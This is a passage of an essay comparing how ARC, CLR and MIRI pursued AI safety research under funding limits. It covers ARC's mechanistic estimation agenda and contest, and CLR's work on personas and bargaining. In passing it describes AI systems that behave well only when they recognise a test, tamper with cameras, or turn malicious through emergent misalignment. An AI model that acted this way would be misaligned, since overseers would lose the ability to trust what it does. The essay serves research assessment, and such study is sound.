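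2. Its squared error is no larger than the variance divided by *N*.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and not by generalising from samples.

An explanation could simply state the average without explaining it, so ARC also requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, with the error averaged over those questions. For practical use, finding the explanation should take no more computation than training the network.

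A single artificial neuron gives a simple example of a mechanistic estimate. A common type passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is

1 ÷ √(2π) = 0.399.

Someone who averaged 100 random outputs would typically be off by about 0.06, whereas the formula is exact and needs no samples.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a program has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its outputs average zero. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the 100 known outputs, keep the estimate of zero for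 the rest, and give 100 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.1. It could give 1 only if it had an explanation of why the program always outputs 1. This approach makes sense for an AI system that may behave well only when it recognises a test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program.

The principle gives ARC a test it can fail. For a given kind of network, researchers can give an estimator and a sampler the same amount of computation and see which comes closer to the average over a huge number of runs.

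The principle is only that a good estimator exists, so a failed one does not refute it. ARC could also dispute whether a successful method is mechanistic. But if ARC kept failing to match sampling on simple networks, its researchers would have a clear reason to lose confidence in the principle.

By late 2025 ARC had some successes. *Competing with sampling* reported a method for estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes, and another that matched sampling in experiments on simple networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended the first method to other mathematical problems. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator must account for. ARC had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

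### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He put the plan's chance of full success at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC supported him in writing up his objections and told readers about them on its blog.

His main worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. Anyone explaining the model has to treat this as a brute fact. But if they can also treat the model's good behavior when asked as a brute fact, their explanation can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending.

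Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it found any deception.

Some explanations would also have to mention goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, an explanation for an AI system guarding a diamond could be that its goal is to have the cameras show the diamond and it is good at achieving that. This explanation would be equally true of a system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

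Finally, he questioned the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids of ones and minus ones, to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Under the principle, ARC had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the argument.

ARC's first answer came from one of Matolcsi's former colleagues, who suggested that a good theory of explanations would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. After more thought, the colleague conceded that no realistic use of the theory could avoid the problem of brute facts.

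In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer. ARC now aimed to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only if they were about the data. For instance, it would need to explain how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, but not why "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact about the world. The fact that a model always behaves well is nearly as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's method should look for simpler facts underlying it.

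The same researcher said ARC no longer needed to decide which behaviour deserved an explanation. One explanation would cover the whole model, and the estimator would work out unimportant details as needed. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn.

This addresses Matolcsi's first two objections but makes the plan more ambitious, as the researcher admitted. Matolcsi welcomed the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. By ARC's own account, as of June 2026 it had spent very little time on real-world data and did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator. The ARC researcher who wrote that account said continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

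Matolcsi also described a problem with feedback. He had offered to explain ARC's plans to the public, but put it off for more than a year because he never felt able to present them the way Christiano and another senior researcher, Mark Xu, saw them. MIRI had a similar difficulty with Daniel Dewey in 2016, but Matolcsi, unlike Dewey, was a full-time member of the team. Critics can engage more easily with the matching sampling principle because ARC has written down what an estimator must do.

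### A contest anyone could enter

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to beat its methods in a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described the task. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Every program had the same computing budget, and sampling was allowed. The organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but AIcrowd said the contest results would settle the question.

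ARC already had a method that beat sampling on wide networks. It calculates statistics of the signals in one layer, such as their average and spread, and uses them to work out those of the next. But the formula for a single neuron is exact only if its input follows a normal distribution. After the first layer the signals follow one only roughly, so small errors build up from layer to layer.

The first phase was a hard test of this method because the networks had 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up round. The phase offered $50,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. Sampling did better than the organisers had hoped, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods tended to be variations of it.

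*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, found the same pattern. A version of ARC's method had a 46-fold advantage in four-layer networks, but only a 1.3-fold advantage in 32-layer networks. Several teams found mechanistic calculations more useful for improving a sampler than for replacing it. A prize for the best score gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret, and the survey could not cover the leading entries because their creators had published nothing about them.

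For the second phase, which offered another $100,000, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, and said openly that they wanted to help methods like ARC's. This seems to have worked to some extent. In September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a one-person entry that used a version of ARC's method and stood around tenth. ARC also offered separate prizes for ideas that advanced its research, and AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* left the choice of winners to ARC's discretion. AIcrowd was due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026.

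The first phase counts somewhat against ARC's existing methods but only slightly against the principle, because entrants had about six weeks and a better mechanistic method may exist. The second phase used wider, shallower networks, which made it a fairer comparison of methods under development but a weaker test of whether they work in general. Still, ARC offered outsiders $150,000 to do better than it had, and the organisers reported an unwelcome result within weeks. MIRI never put its 2017 research directions to a similar test.

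### A conjecture that failed

ARC received a clearer answer in December 2026, about a stronger version of its principle. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N*. If one adds up the errors for one sample, two samples, three samples and so on, the total is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding total finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. This exact condition could have replaced the vague word "mechanistic". AI systems are good at searching for things with exact definitions, so they might then have found the estimators.

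In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported finding estimators of this kind for several problems. They were about to publish when an unreleased OpenAI model, which they were using in a collaboration with the company, found a counterexample to the conjecture. They checked the counterexample with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample refuted one formal version of the conjecture and made it very likely that the main version is false.

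ARC had spent about six months and a person-year of work on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues called this a "strategic mistake", even given what they knew at the time, because they should have expected that AI could soon settle such a formal problem. They released the paper almost as it was, with the counterexample, and moved on to more conceptual work. Other researchers can see what ARC tried and why it failed, which they cannot do for MIRI's 2017 directions.

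ARC's confidence in the matching sampling principle fell only slightly. This is reasonable, since the counterexample doesn't apply to this weaker claim, but it also shows the limits of the test. ARC can have a conjecture refuted, or lose a contest, and still keep its agenda, so someone has to decide how many such losses would justify abandoning it.

Christiano has come closer than most to saying when his institute would know it was failing. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. Christiano thought existing alignment methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman, and he considered ARC the most promising backup. He gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If ARC was going to fail, he said, there was a significant probability it would find out within six to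 twelve months.

This gives donors a date at which to ask whether the work has failed, which MIRI's 2019 appeal did not. It isn't a rule for stopping, though, because it doesn't specify what result would count as failure.

### CLR and its reserves

CLR studies how to prevent s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It took its present name in 2020, when it combined the related work of two older organisations and had about ten full-time staff. It focused mainly on conflict between powerful AI systems. For example, two systems acting for rival countries might threaten each other and then carry out the threats.

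The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) finances were already tight when it reviewed 2020, and it reported that its reserves had "decreased significantly". Another organisation, CERR, had promised to pay roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs, but this was not enough, so CLR also held a December fundraiser.

Five years later the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 and maintain its target of 12 months of reserves. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute had also supported some of its experiments. CLR's reserve target is half of what Soares wanted for MIRI in 2016. Even if CLR meets that target, one bad year of fundraising could force it to cut staff.

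CLR's leadership also changed often. Its director left in June 2020. Another director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left that August, and Niels Warncke then led the experimental work.

### Personas and safe Pareto improvements

One of the two main topics CLR settled on during 2025 was AI personas, the characters a language model can take on, such as a helpful assistant or a malicious schemer. CLR contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated situations. It also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers tell the model during training to behave badly, so that it learns to do so on request rather than as part of its general character.

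The other topic was safe Pareto improvements. These are agreements that change how two parties handle a conflict so that both do at least as well as they would have done, however the bargaining turns out. Suppose two AI systems dispute a resource worth 10 points:

| What they do | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both compromise | 5 points each | 5 points each |
| One demands everything and the other gives in | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
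| Both demand everything | They fight, and each loses 5 | They simulate the fight, and each loses 1 |

The agreement doesn't require either system to give in more often, so accepting it doesn't weaken either one's bargaining position. But a milder conflict might tempt both to demand everything more often. If they fought one time in five before the agreement and each lost 5 points per fight, they lost an average of 1 point per encounter. If the agreement reduced the loss to 1 point per fight but they now fought every time, they would lose just as much on average, and they would also lose the benefits of compromise. So they must bargain as if the old stakes still applied. CLR has been studying when AI systems would fail to use such agreements by default and when attempts to promote them could backfire, and it has begun to draft policies that AI companies could adopt.

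The two topics differ greatly in how much feedback they can get. Researchers with a suitable language model can check whether a training method produces a malicious persona, and CLR reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the work on emergent misalignment, but nobody can yet observe two superhuman systems bargaining over the future. Much of CLR's research on when to intervene also remains unpublished. In 2020 CLR reviewed its own work only internally and planned to ask outside experts to assess it. In 2025 it planned to seek plenty of comments on its proposals from people at AI companies and from others who worked on s-risks. The people who worked on s-risks understand the subject but probably share many of CLR's assumptions.

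### Whether a short runway caused the turn

A sceptic could see CLR's turn to personas as a result of pressure to conform. Experiments on language models are popular with researchers and funders, and an institute with a year's funding needs to please both. The grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute did pay for this kind of work, specifically research on whether certain kinds of training make models spiteful.

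The evidence for this explanation is weak. CLR was also short of money in 2020, but it responded by planning more research on bargaining and malevolence, so a lack of money alone can't explain why the change came in 2025. The change of leaders fits the timing better, and so does the discovery of emergent misalignment, which gave CLR a new way to study malicious AI.

CLR's change of direction was also smaller than it looks. In 2020 it was already planning technical work on how AI systems might come to want to cause suffering, and building software for experiments on cooperation. Its work on safe Pareto improvements continues its research on bargaining. In 2025 it was still working on acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. CLR would probably have dropped that topic first if it had mainly wanted to look respectable.

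A short runway may still have had a small effect. If CLR could afford to hire only a few people, it had a reason to choose researchers whose work could attract further grants. To find out, one would need to know what CLR would have done with several years of unrestricted money.

### The three institutes side by side

| | MIRI | ARC | CLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | Little until 2017, and more than four years of runway by the end of 2021 | Less than a year of runway at the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023 | A target of 12 months, after reserves fell in 2020 |
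| **Openness** | Main agent-foundations papers public, 2017 directions private | Papers, failed conjecture and contest public | Experiments mostly public, much other research private |
| **Source of tests** | Proofs, invited reviewers and the leaders' own judgement | Comparisons with sampling, proofs and counterexamples | Experiments on language models, but few tests of its work on conflict |
| **Fate of the agenda** | MIRI ended both programmes, and former staff continued agent foundations | Continues after several changes of approach | Continues with more emphasis on experiments |

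ARC and CLR show that an unusual agenda can last without large reserves, and MIRI shows that large reserves are not always enough to sustain one. But three cases can't establish how much difference secure funding usually makes.

The comparison is limited partly because all three institutes lasted long enough to attract attention. Suppose 20 institutes start with a year's money and 15 close within five years. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that a year's money is plenty. Small groups that ran out of money before publishing much would be the most useful additions to this comparison, but they are also the hardest to find.

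The institutes also differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of funding. ARC had less money than MIRI and better tests, but that doesn't mean having less money led it to look for them. ARC studies existing neural networks, while MIRI studied hypothetical ideal reasoners. Even if a donor had given ARC ten years of funding in 2025, ARC could still have compared its estimates with random sampling.
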